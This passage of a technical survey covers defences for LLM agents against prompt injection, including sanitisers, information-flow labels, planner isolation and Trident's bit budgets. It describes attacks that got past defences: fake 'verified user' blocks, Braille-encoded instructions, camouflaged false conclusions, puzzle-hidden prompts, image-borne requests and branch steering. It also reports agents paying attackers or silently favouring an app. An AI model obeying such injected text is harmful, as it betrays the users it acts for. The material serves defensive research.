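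The standard attacks were also easy to recognise, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote harder ones for AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, where none of the standard attacks had got past the sanitiser. Templates that disguised the instruction as trustworthy metadata raised the success rate to 12.5%. An attacking LLM that revised its text up to ten times, using feedback from the defence, brought the total to 30%.

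One successful attack placed an obvious injection next to a block labelled as a verified request from the user. The sanitiser deleted the obvious injection but kept the block as "legitimate authenticated user metadata". In another case, the attacker wrote the standard AgentDojo injection in Braille inside a hotel review. The sanitiser reported removing the Braille but had translated it into English, and the agent booked the attacker's hotel.

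The sanitiser's prompt would be little help with the caterer's email. The user asked the agent to do what the email says, so both of the attacker's lines are arguably related to the user's task.

### Injections in the style of the task

*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested injections that contain no obvious command. An attacking LLM read a professional document and added a false conclusion in the same style. In a report on an investment fund, for example, it wrote that the medium-high risk rating was too conservative and the true risk was low. The 3,510 trials covered 45 tasks in finance, law and general topics, with three fairly small models as agents.

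Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed a plain "ignore all previous instructions" attack, but it adopted the false conclusion in 14.4% of the camouflaged trials. Spotlighting reduced this to 6.7%, a difference of seven trials in 90. It did not help Llama 3.1 8B, where 22.2% of the attacks succeeded without the defence and 23.3% with it. Sandwiching did not help Llama either. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, stopped few of the attacks and reduced the number of tasks that all three models completed.

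Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the document in neutral language before the agent reads it, was the best of the defences. It cut attack success to 4.4% for Haiku, 10.0% for Llama and 3.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had started at 21.1%. All three agents also completed more tasks. According to Pai, this is because paraphrasing removes the authoritative tone that these attacks rely on but keeps the facts.

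That would not help with the caterer's email, where the injected line is a false statement of fact, because a faithful paraphrase would still include the new account number. Pai found that finance was the riskiest of the three fields, with attacks succeeding in 27% to 33% of undefended trials. In 91 of 141 successful attacks, the agent's answer had the same form as a legitimate conclusion, which Pai calls the "fundamental limit of input-side defenses".

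The documents were synthetic, and an LLM judged the outcomes. The attacks were designed to cause wrong conclusions, not tool calls, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such an attack would lead to a payment.

### Why these filters stay probabilistic

A filter has to determine what a text means and whether the user would want the planner to act on it. The text alone may not be enough, since the caterer and an attacker could both write "our bank details have changed". A filter that receives only the text has to treat both messages the same way, and a monitor that receives only the proposed call has the same limitation.

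The attacker also writes in the language that the filter reads, and can keep rewording an injection until it passes. Bhattarai and Vu argue that learned separation is forgeable, and they extend this argument to filters that read the same stream of text as the planner. Fixed rules have a similar weakness. SPILLWAY's sanitiser will always remove a sentence that matches its rule about changed accounts, but nobody can list every way of telling a customer to pay somewhere else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

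A filter that checks only text misses words that arrive in an image. Bhattarai and Vu describe an agent that can read images but filters only text. The attacker sends a photograph of a forbidden request with the message "can you help with the assignment in this photo?" The filter passes the harmless message, and the model reads the request in the picture. A scanned invoice from a caterer could carry false bank details past the filter in the same way. To close this gap, the application has to filter every form of input that the planner can read, including text extracted from images, though the extraction can make mistakes.

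### A limit from cryptography

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no filter that runs significantly faster than the model it protects can solve the problem for every model. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation, even with many computers working in parallel.

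In a well-known candidate puzzle, the solver must compute r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two secret primes p and q. Without the primes, the only known method is to start with r and square t times in a row. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful instruction. The attacker encodes the puzzle and the encrypted instruction so that together they look like random bits.
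2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each word from the likely candidates. The attacker runs a small model with the prepared bits in place of the random numbers, and it produces an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The filter cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, because it does not have time to solve the puzzle.
4. The protected model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

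The theorem shows that such a model can exist, so no general method can produce a fast filter that protects every possible model. This matters because developers usually choose filters that are much smaller than the planner. A related theorem covers filters that may edit the prompt, as a sanitiser does. It applies if a watermark can be hidden in text and survive those edits.

However, the authors designed the protected model in the proof to decode hidden instructions, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary planner isn't designed to look for a puzzle in the wording of an email. The theorem therefore doesn't show that existing planners have this weakness, or that filters often fail against real attacks. It also doesn't cover a filter with as much computing time as the model.

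For agents with narrow permissions, Ball and colleagues go too far in concluding that no filter outside a model can make it safe. They prove a similar result for filters on a model's output, but note that such filters are easy to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognise. For example, a program can readily recognise a payment to an account that is not on file.

### What sanitising adds to later checks

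Lim and colleagues measured what their sanitiser adds to a deterministic check on where each tool call sends data or money. In tests with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the check alone stopped every call to an attacker's target. Adding the sanitiser raised the share of tasks completed under attack by 10.5 percentage points for workplace chat and 10 points for travel. A planner that has read an injection may keep proposing the attacker's calls and neglect the user's task, even if those calls all fail.

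The sanitiser also protected a weaker part of the system, an LLM judge that can overturn some refusals. SPILLWAY includes the judge because a strict check also blocks legitimate calls. Without the sanitiser, the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user asked the agent to "pay the bill". The sanitiser prevented this, because SPILLWAY does not let the judge approve an account number that the sanitiser has removed.

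With no attack, the complete system completed 52.2% of tasks, against 54.0% for undefended agents, a small average loss. An LLM sanitiser can cause a larger loss, as the firewall study found. If the sanitiser removes 70% of an adaptive attacker's attempts, later checks have far fewer to deal with. But the remaining attempts will tend to be those that look most like ordinary business, and a later check that relies on similar judgement may miss them too.

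## Tracking where data came from

An attacker can reword an injection to get it past a filter, but rewording doesn't change where the text came from. Information-flow control relies on that origin. Software labels each piece of data as it enters the system, passes the label on to everything computed from that data, and checks the labels before an action takes effect. Dorothy Denning set out the underlying mathematics in 1976.

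### Labels and joins

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data. Costa and colleagues give an example in which A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. A summary of both could contain material from either, so only people with access to both may read it:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join, the least restrictive label that still respects the restrictions on both inputs.

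An integrity label records whether data came from a trusted (T) or untrusted (U) source. Data derived from both gets the join of their labels, T ⊔ U = U, so a single untrusted sentence makes a whole summary untrusted.

Labels form a lattice when they are ordered by how restrictive they are and every pair has a join. (Strictly, a lattice also needs the opposite operation, a meet, which Costa and colleagues do not use.) Each item carries one label for trust and one for secrecy. Trusted public data is at the bottom of the order and untrusted secret data is at the top. Data may flow only to places whose labels are at least as restrictive as its own.

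### The agent loop with labels

Costa and colleagues built these labels into an agent called FIDES. In its simplest form, the loop works as follows.

1. The system message and the user's request start out trusted and public.
2. The conversation as a whole carries one label, the join of the labels of all its messages.
3. The application sends the conversation to the model and gives the reply the conversation's label. Nobody can say exactly which messages influenced the reply, so the loop assumes that all of them did.
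4. If the reply is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument get the same label.
5. A policy check compares these labels with the limits set for that tool. A call that fails the check does not run.
6. If the call runs, its result gets the join of the call's labels and the labels of all data the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes gets this label too, so data cannot lose its label by passing through a file.
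7. The application adds the result to the conversation, whose label may then become more restrictive.

A tool can give a whole result one label or label each field separately. For example, a mail tool could mark the sender's address as trusted and the body of the email as untrusted.

In the caterer's case, the conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the mail tool returns the email. Every call the agent proposes after that is also untrusted, including the ones the user wanted.

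### Two policies

FIDES has two basic policies, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action lets a consequential call run only if the decision to make it, and the arguments that matter, come from a trusted context. Permitted flow lets a call send data only to people who may read that data. The table shows what would happen to the agent's calls after it has read the caterer's email, assuming Jane may read everything in the message to her.

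| Call | Permitted flow alone | Trusted action alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice, to either account | runs | blocked | blocked |
| Send the attendee list to the outside address | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Tell Jane that it is done | runs | blocked | blocked |

Rules on permitted data flows limit only where data can go. They do not by themselves stop an injection from taking over the planner, so the attacker still gets the money.

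If trusted action is the only policy enforced, an agent can still send secrets to people who shouldn't have them, but only before any untrusted text has entered the conversation. Costa and colleagues assume that such a disclosure is intentional. This assumption is slightly too generous, since they also warn that models misread honest requests, which could lead an agent to disclose secrets by mistake.

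Requiring both policies gives the strongest protection but stops the agent from even writing to Jane. Kolluri and colleagues require only one for tools that send data, which would allow the message to Jane and still block the attendee list. Payments would need a trusted context, so the agent could not pay the genuine invoice without a person's approval.

### What FIDES guarantees

The formal guarantee is a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let the function g describe the combined effect on stored data of the steps an agent takes starting from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to agree on everything public, so an outsider would see no difference if someone swapped the secrets and repeated the same steps. The formal model treats the LLM as deterministic, so the same input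 always produces the same reply.

The definition holds the steps fixed, so it does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent reads its user's calendar and opens an airline's web page only if the user has a trip coming up. If the policy treats opening web pages as harmless, the airline can infer the trip from its visitor log, even though the agent copied nothing from the calendar. The definition also does not cover the timing of calls or the length of network packets.

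Noninterference would rule out the leak through the visitor log, because it also covers the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues found it too restrictive because, in practice, it would forbid any call with publicly visible effects after any call that might have read a secret. An agent that had looked at a calendar could no longer book a flight. They accept a weaker guarantee instead, and note that TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, does the same.

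### Noninterference for a whole language

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, including programs that prompt a model for code and then run it. The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs, and the theorems apply directly to the interpreter that calls the model.

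They were partly responding to errors in existing trackers, such as a leak they describe in CaMeL, an earlier defence that also tracks labels. In their example, a program sets two public variables, tmp and rich, to true. If a secret bank balance is above some limit, the program sets tmp to false, and tmp becomes secret. If tmp is still true, the program then sets rich to false. When the balance is high, the program skips that last assignment, so rich stays true and the tracker leaves it labelled public. If the program then sends an email only when rich is true, the email reveals that the balance is high.

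LLMbda avoids this kind of error by also labelling the program's current position. Anything computed inside a branch that depends on a secret counts as secret, and the interpreter stops the run if such a branch tries to add to a public conversation.

Because models choose their words at random, the theorem compares probabilities. If two starting points look the same to an observer and every run finishes, the observer sees each possible outcome with the same probability from either one. If some runs never finish, or the interpreter stops them, the statistical distance between the two outcome distributions is at most (p₁ + p₂)/2, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of not finishing from each starting point. An observer may therefore learn a little from whether a run was stopped. This matters more when other software keeps restarting the agent, since each attempt can reveal another bit. Garby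 and colleagues found an untracked retry loop of this kind around CaMeL.

To keep agents useful, LLMbda lets a program endorse data, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot leak secrets, though endorsement can still let an attacker choose what the agent does. In AgentDojo's banking tests with no attack, an LLMbda agent using GPT-5.2 completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 without its policy checks and 18 with them. Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs against the LLMbda agent. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

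This closely resembles the caterer example. The agent had decided to trust the file before seeing its contents, and blocking the attack would have meant refusing all such tasks. With endorsement turned off, the attack failed, but an agent using Qwen3.7-plus completed 30 of 48 runs, down from 36. These differences are rough estimates because there were only 16 different tasks.

### Label creep

Joining labels can only make them more restrictive. As an agent works, restrictive labels spread until the agent can do very little, which is known as label creep.

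An agent that replans after each result sends the whole conversation back to the model before every action, so one untrusted message restricts every later call, whether or not it influenced that call. Ordinary programs have this problem too, but they keep values in separate variables, and a compiler can often trace which inputs reach which output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists precise label propagation through LLMs among the problems developers still need to solve.

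The agent may also restrict itself unnecessarily by reading data it doesn't need. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the planner fetched a list of chat channels even though the user had named the channel, and the list made the conversation untrusted.

Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email that lists ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential call. Once the agent has read the email, a person must approve each of the ten calls. If the user instead endorses the email before the agent reads it, one approval is enough. But the user then vouches for everything in the email, so someone who endorsed the caterer's email would also be vouching for the false bank details.

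Developers can also keep labels from spreading. FIDES does this by hiding untrusted results from the planner. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the main agent can have a sub-agent do the reading, so that only the sub-agent's label becomes more restrictive. The sub-agent may still use any tools its label allows. It returns a labelled result, which the main agent cannot inspect without taking on the label.

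Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of label creep for an agent using Qwen3 8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Combined with a policy like FIDES's, it blocked all 34 attack calls, though that is a small sample. Because the labels depend on an estimate, the policy check no longer gives a deterministic guarantee.

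### How far system design helps

If one agent's conversation fills up with labels, dividing the work among several agents might keep some agents unlabelled. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without a language model. Each simulated task was a random network of 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The program divided the calls among five agents and marked between 4 and 20 calls as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received or passed on labelled information, kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task.

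The study simulated 10 million runs for each of ten ways of connecting the agents, including a ring, a star with a central orchestrator, and a mesh in which every agent could talk to every other. It measured utility loss as the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

Utility loss depended strongly on how the agents were connected. Its rank correlation was −0.96 with density (the share of possible direct links that existed) and as high as 0.87 with the average number of steps between two agents. In a sparse network, information has to pass through agents that do not need it, and those agents pick up its label. With four sensitive calls, a star network lost about 5 percentage points more utility than a network with exactly the links each task needed.

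Using more agents reduced the loss, and so did giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents. But in the best-connected networks, the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Some loss remained in every design, including the one with ideal links. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents will also need safe ways to relax labels.

Part of this conclusion follows from the study's measure of loss. Sensitive calls always count towards the loss, so a task with 4 sensitive calls out of 20 loses at least 20% in any network. The correlations come from only nine networks, and a labelled call isn't necessarily blocked. The study is useful for comparing designs, but not for predicting how many tasks a real agent would fail.

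### Labels that outlast a task

Many agents store information for later use, and malicious data can be stored with it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent saved the account number without its label, nothing shows that the number came from outside.

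SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a short description. On Tuesday the planner receives only the description and writes a complete plan that retrieves the invoice by reference. A checker restores the stored label and follows it through the whole plan before any tool runs. The checker also tracks decisions, so if a plan pays only when the invoice is marked "overdue", the payment inherits the invoice's label. SPA would reject Tuesday's plan if the payment tool requires trusted inputs.

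Such rejections are common. In AgentDojo tests with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, the label checks lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version of the tasks split over several requests.

The security benefit is harder to see, because planning in advance had already stopped almost all attacks. The label checks lowered attack success from 0.4% to zero on single requests, and from 0.3% to 0.2% on the split tasks. Even without label checks and with stored values visible to the planner, attackers succeeded in only 0.6% of runs. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the standard attack they used is a weak test of delayed injections. The drawbacks of persistent labels are therefore much better established than their benefit.

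### Labels inside a shell

An email tool does one predictable thing, but a shell command can start other programs, read hundreds of files and contact several servers, so nobody can reliably work out the right label from the command's text. Flowsh (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) instead watches what the command does while it runs.

The command starts with the label of the agent's conversation. Flowsh combines that label with those of every file the command opens and every server it contacts. It holds changes to files in a temporary layer until the command finishes, and applies them if the final label permits. Network requests cannot be taken back, so Flowsh checks each one before it leaves. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, because the page's address can carry a secret. Flowsh saves the label with each changed file, so a later command that opens the file takes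 on that label, even in a new session.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that a call was safe. On 17 office and programming tasks, Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed task and the sandbox needed 6.7. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Flowsh needed 0.4 and the sandbox 9.7. Flowsh's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the sandbox's on the office and programming tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. The approver was simulated and never made a mistake, so the study does not show whether real users would decide better when asked less often.

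Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with nobody to approve actions. It blocked all 40 attacks, even though they let the attacker dictate the model's output once the injection had reached it. But it completed only 6 of 27 runs that needed both untrusted and confidential data. Some of the restrictions are unnecessary, because Flowsh gives one label to the whole command. If a command writes a file and then opens a confidential one, the first file is labelled confidential too.

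### Who assigns the labels

All these systems depend on data being labelled correctly when it enters, because a proof about how labels spread doesn't protect against a wrong initial label. Kolluri and colleagues limit their guarantee to cases where "data is appropriately labeled", and Garby and colleagues make the developer responsible for labelling sources correctly.

Tests usually avoid this problem. AgentDojo doesn't label which data is untrusted, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company deploying an agent can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

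Agents often cannot count on tools to label their data. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, offers only a few optional annotations. It proposes making them mandatory, but an agent that picks tools from an open market would still need a reason to trust the annotations. *APPA* (2026) lets developers add labels gradually and also works with tools that have none yet. Flowsh gives unlabelled files a default label and applies a single label to everything from a given server. For a site like GitHub, where anyone can post, that label will be either too strict or too permissive.

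The caterer's email would defeat a sensible rule that labels mail from colleagues as trusted. Jane forwarded it, so a mail server that authenticates senders would correctly identify it as coming from a colleague. The attacker's account number would then be labelled trusted as well, and the trusted-action policy would allow the payment. To label the message correctly, the mail tool would have to separate Jane's own words from the text she forwarded, or treat the whole message as untrusted.

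## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A planner that never reads the caterer's email cannot follow instructions an attacker added to it. But the user wants the agent to act on the email, so some part of the agent has to read it. Several designs have a second model with no tools do this. The designs differ mainly in how much of this model's output reaches the planner.

### Two models and a controller

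*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into three parts. A privileged model acts as the planner, takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because an injection may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant follows these steps:

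1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise VAR1. The controller inserts the real text into the prompt.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the planner that it is ready.
4. The planner asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The planner never reads the summary either, since an injection could make the quarantined model repeat the attacker's instructions in it.

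Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and one mistake that lets raw text reach the planner undoes the protection. The user also still reads the summary, which might persuade them to paste private data into a stranger's web page.

The pattern also fails to protect the data used in an action, even when it protects the choice of action. Suppose the planner uses the quarantined model to extract the caterer's account number, then pays the account stored as VAR3. If an attacker has planted a false number in the untrusted text, the attacker gets the money even though that number never reached the planner.

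### Fixing the plan first

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by adding policies on where data may go. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete Python program before the agent reads any data. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when a step needs to extract something from text. The interpreter also records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. A policy could therefore block a payment to an account whose number came from an email.

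The fixed program gives CaMeL control-flow integrity, which means every action follows a plan made only from trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a step.

The planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so developers must add the exact format of every result to the tool descriptions. The code also cannot respond to results the planner didn't anticipate. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The planner's code then used that data as if it were correct.

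CaMeL's planner still reads tool descriptions, which an attacker may have written. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues) demonstrates the danger on an earlier system called IsolateGPT. A user with two fare apps installed asks for a taxi fare. One app's description contains an instruction to leave out its competitor, and the planner follows it without telling the user.

ACE avoids this by planning before it looks at the installed apps.

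1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It invents the abstract apps it needs, such as a document loader and a text summariser, and writes a program that uses them.
2. Another model compares each abstract app with the real apps on the system. It judges each pair separately, so that one app's description cannot affect the judgement of another app.
3. A program checks the finished plan against rules about which data may flow to which app.
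4. Each app then runs in isolation and receives only the data it needs.

The planner has to predict what kinds of app exist, which works because most apps belong to familiar groups. The matching model reads each app's description, so a misleading description might still get an app assigned a role it should not have, but it cannot change the steps of the plan.

### Hiding only what would restrict the agent

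FIDES, the agent built by Costa and colleagues, chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns a result, the application shows the planner only the fields whose labels would leave the conversation's label unchanged, and replaces the others with variable names. For the caterer's email, the planner might see the sender's address but a variable name in place of the body. This keeps the conversation trusted and avoids the label creep that would otherwise block every later payment.

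The planner can put these names in the arguments of a tool call. The application then substitutes the real data, which keeps its own label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient for a message and still allow an untrusted body.

FIDES's planner can also open a variable and read its contents, which adds the variable's label to the conversation. In tests on AgentDojo without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables and then continuing its task. No real attack succeeded against a simpler planner that could not open variables, or against FIDES with the policy checks on.

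Hiding data can also lead the planner to guess. One task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, and it changed the password because one amount was high. The change broke no rule, but a planner that had read the description might have decided differently.

### Tasks that no fixed sequence can finish

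Costa and colleagues give a formal definition of a data-dependent task. Let D be the set of possible states of the stored data when the task begins. For each state d in D, let S(d) be the set of sequences of tool calls, each with its final response, that complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every state:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data-dependent if the calls it requires depend on what the data contains, and data-independent otherwise. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the same two calls work whatever the emails contain. Checking those emails for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar is data-dependent.

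The caterer task is data-dependent too, because the right sequence of actions depends on what the email says. If the email contains only an invoice, the agent should make one payment and write to Jane. If the caterer also asks when to collect the serving dishes, the agent should reply to that question as well.

A CaMeL program can contain branches, so it can complete a data-dependent task if the planner foresees the possibilities. A meeting request needs only one if-statement, but a caterer could ask for almost anything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the possibilities for agents that look at the screen to operate a computer. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps in a plan never ran. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of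 leading models working without the restriction.

Branches alone would probably not be enough for the caterer task. *Trident* tests CaMeL on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, most of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. A more flexible plan would not by itself have prevented the refusals.

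### Answers from a fixed list

A planner can adapt to an email without reading it if the quarantined model answers questions about it, which Willison allowed for in 2023. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and safely pass it to the planner.

FIDES records the type of each answer in its labels. It ranks yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text, according to how much information each can carry. For the meeting task, the planner first asks whether the emails contain a meeting request, and reads only "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, it asks for the details as a variable and passes them to the calendar without reading them. A policy can allow actions based on an untrusted yes-or-no answer while rejecting those based on untrusted text.

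Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no answer is unlikely to deliver an injection. They left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need them, so those tests do not show how well restricted answers work. FIDES also does not track how much information the planner receives across multiple answers, so in principle a planner could reconstruct the whole injection by asking eight yes-or-no questions about each character.

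### Counting the answers in bits

Trident keeps that total. It divides the work among three models:

- the planner proposes tool calls and questions, and never reads untrusted text;
- the data model reads untrusted text to answer the questions, but has no tools and starts afresh each time;
- the policy model writes rules for the task from trusted inputs alone.

A reference monitor checks everything the models produce. It passes an answer to the planner only if the question allowed a finite set of values. It stores any other answer and gives the planner a sealed handle, a name the planner can use to pass the answer on without seeing it.

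Each answer the planner sees can carry at most log₂(n) bits of information, where n is the number of possible answers. The table shows the main kinds of question.

| Question | What the planner sees | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Check a condition | yes or no | 1 |
| Sort into one of k categories | the category | log₂ k |
| Select one of n candidates | the candidate, or "none" | log₂ (n + 1) |
| Count up to N | a number from 0 to N | log₂ (N + 1) |
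| Extract details | a sealed handle | 0 |
| Write a text | a sealed handle | 0 |

The monitor also counts less obvious signals, such as the length of a list. It counts the same amount whatever the answer is, because an amount that varied with the answer would itself reveal information. The monitor rejects any question designed to return an account number or a passage of text as a visible answer.

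An administrator sets two budgets before the task. The influence budget, β, covers answers, and the feedback budget, σ, covers learning whether a query or tool call succeeded. The planner's one-word notice of success or failure usually uses one bit of σ, because an attacker may be able to cause a failure. The monitor refuses to run a query or call if too little of a budget remains.

### The caterer's email in twelve traces

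For the caterer's email, the planner sends the data model one form with four fields. The first two are whether the email contains an invoice, which counts as 1 bit, and which of the company's three registered vendors sent it, which counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The other two are the amount and a draft reply, which the planner receives as sealed handles. The notice that the query succeeded or failed counts as 1 bit of feedback.

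The total is about 3.58 bits, and the number of observable traces is at most

2 × 3 × 2 = 12

Whatever the attacker writes in the email, there are at most 12 possible sequences of visible proposals, replies and calls. The actual number here is seven: one for a failed query, which returns no answers, and one for each of the six possible pairs of answers.

The planner then looks up the chosen vendor in the company's own records and proposes a payment to the account listed there. Whether the payment succeeds adds another bit. *Trident* counts 10 traces for this longer version, well below the 32 that budgets of 3 and 2 bits would permit. The total is 10 if the planner proposes a payment only when there is an invoice: six traces with an invoice, three without one, and one for a failed query.

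### The bounded-influence theorem

*Trident* states the general result as a theorem. An attacker can produce at most ⌊2^(β+σ)⌋ observable traces when the trusted inputs, the random choices of the models and tools, and the user's decisions are held fixed.

If the charged replies so far are the same in two runs, the planner has the same information in both and makes the same proposal. The runs can therefore differ only after a charged reply differs, so the sequence of charged replies determines the whole trace.

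The second step counts the sequences by arranging them as a tree, with a branch for each possible reply. Suppose r bits of the budgets remain, and the next question has m possible replies and costs c bits. The charging rule ensures that m is at most 2^c. If each branch leads to at most 2^(r−c) complete runs, all of them together lead to at most

m × 2^(r−c) ≤ 2^c × 2^(r−c) = 2^r

We get the bound by working back from the ends of the tree to its start, where r = β + σ. If both budgets are zero, the attacker cannot change the trace, but the planner also gets no information from the email.

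The theorem depends on five groups of assumptions:

- every tool call passes through the monitor, and the planner has no other source of information, such as how long a step took;
- tools correctly declare what they read and change;
- the monitor tracks how stored data depends on untrusted content, and treats unknown cases as untrusted;
- the administrator's policy stays fixed, the program that checks policies is sound, and the user is trustworthy;
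- calls run one at a time, and every permitted call succeeds.

The last of these is the least realistic, because mail servers and payment services do fail.

The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs for a formal model of the monitor. The working monitor is a Python program, and a separate tool verified selected parts of it, including the budget accounting and the label checks. The remaining code could contain an error that breaks the guarantee.

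The bound also does not cover the contents of sealed handles. Two runs that pay different amounts have the same observable trace if the amount was sealed in both. An attacker could therefore inflate the caterer's bill without using any of the budget, and only a payment cap would limit the damage.

### What the budgets did in tests

Real tasks need many more questions than a task limited to 12 traces. In the median ReplanInject run, the monitor counted 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Together these come to roughly 24 to 36 bits, which allows between 17 million and 69 billion traces. That is far fewer than the number of different emails an attacker could write, but, unlike 12 traces, too many for anyone to inspect for harmful ones.

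The budgets did not stop anything in the main tests because the researchers set them too high to run out. The researchers credit the results to sealing, the policy and user review. The evidence for sealing is good. The injections in ReplanInject were typically 428 characters long, and undefended planners received most of that text, but no Trident planner received a piece longer than 46 characters. Every piece of at least 24 characters that reached a Trident planner also appeared in a run without an attack or in the planner's own proposals.

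Sealing also seems to have caused few failures. The researchers examined 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed sealed text. In 27, the planner had chosen the wrong record, value or tool.

A replay of the recorded runs, with each budget capped at 32 bits, estimated the effect of tighter budgets. With GPT-4.1 and every approval request granted, attack success fell from 4.1% to 3.1%, while task completion under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. With the other three models, attack success fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%, and task completion fell by 8 to 15 points. A planner told that its budget was small might have asked fewer questions, so the true loss of task completion could be smaller. Even these caps allow up to 2^64 traces, so the theorem explains little of the improvement. The caps probably helped because some attacked runs needed more questions before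 they reached the attacker's call.

### One bit can be enough

The theorem limits how many traces an attacker can choose from, but does not guarantee that any of them is safe. Suppose the planner queries the data model about whether the caterer wants the attendee list, and the data model correctly returns yes. If the policy allows messages with attachments to the caterer's registered address, the planner may send the list, so this one-bit answer determines whether colleagues' dietary and access needs leave the company.

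The budget also does not affect how the planner reasons from an answer. Given the same one-bit answer, a careful planner might withhold the list, while a careless one would send it. Trident does not check whether an answer is true, either. The data model may repeat a lie from the email, and the planner will receive it if it fits the form.

Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering, because false information sends the agent down a harmful branch of an approved plan. In one of their examples, the plan includes a step to find and close any cookie notice. The agent clicks an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice and lands on the attacker's site, even though the attacker has added no step to the plan.

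In 74 tests reported in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), such attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against the version of CaMeL for computer use. That version leaves out CaMeL's data-flow policies, so the result shows that a fixed plan alone does little against this attack.

The COBRA defence attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads any untrusted content, specifying which sites and tools the branch may use and which values it may send. It checks the resulting web requests because the effect of a click can't be determined from the click itself. COBRA stopped every attack in the benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's performance on tasks without attacks. However, it cannot tell whether the condition for taking a branch was true, so a false observation can trigger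 a harmful action if the branch's limits allow it.

### Several agents working together

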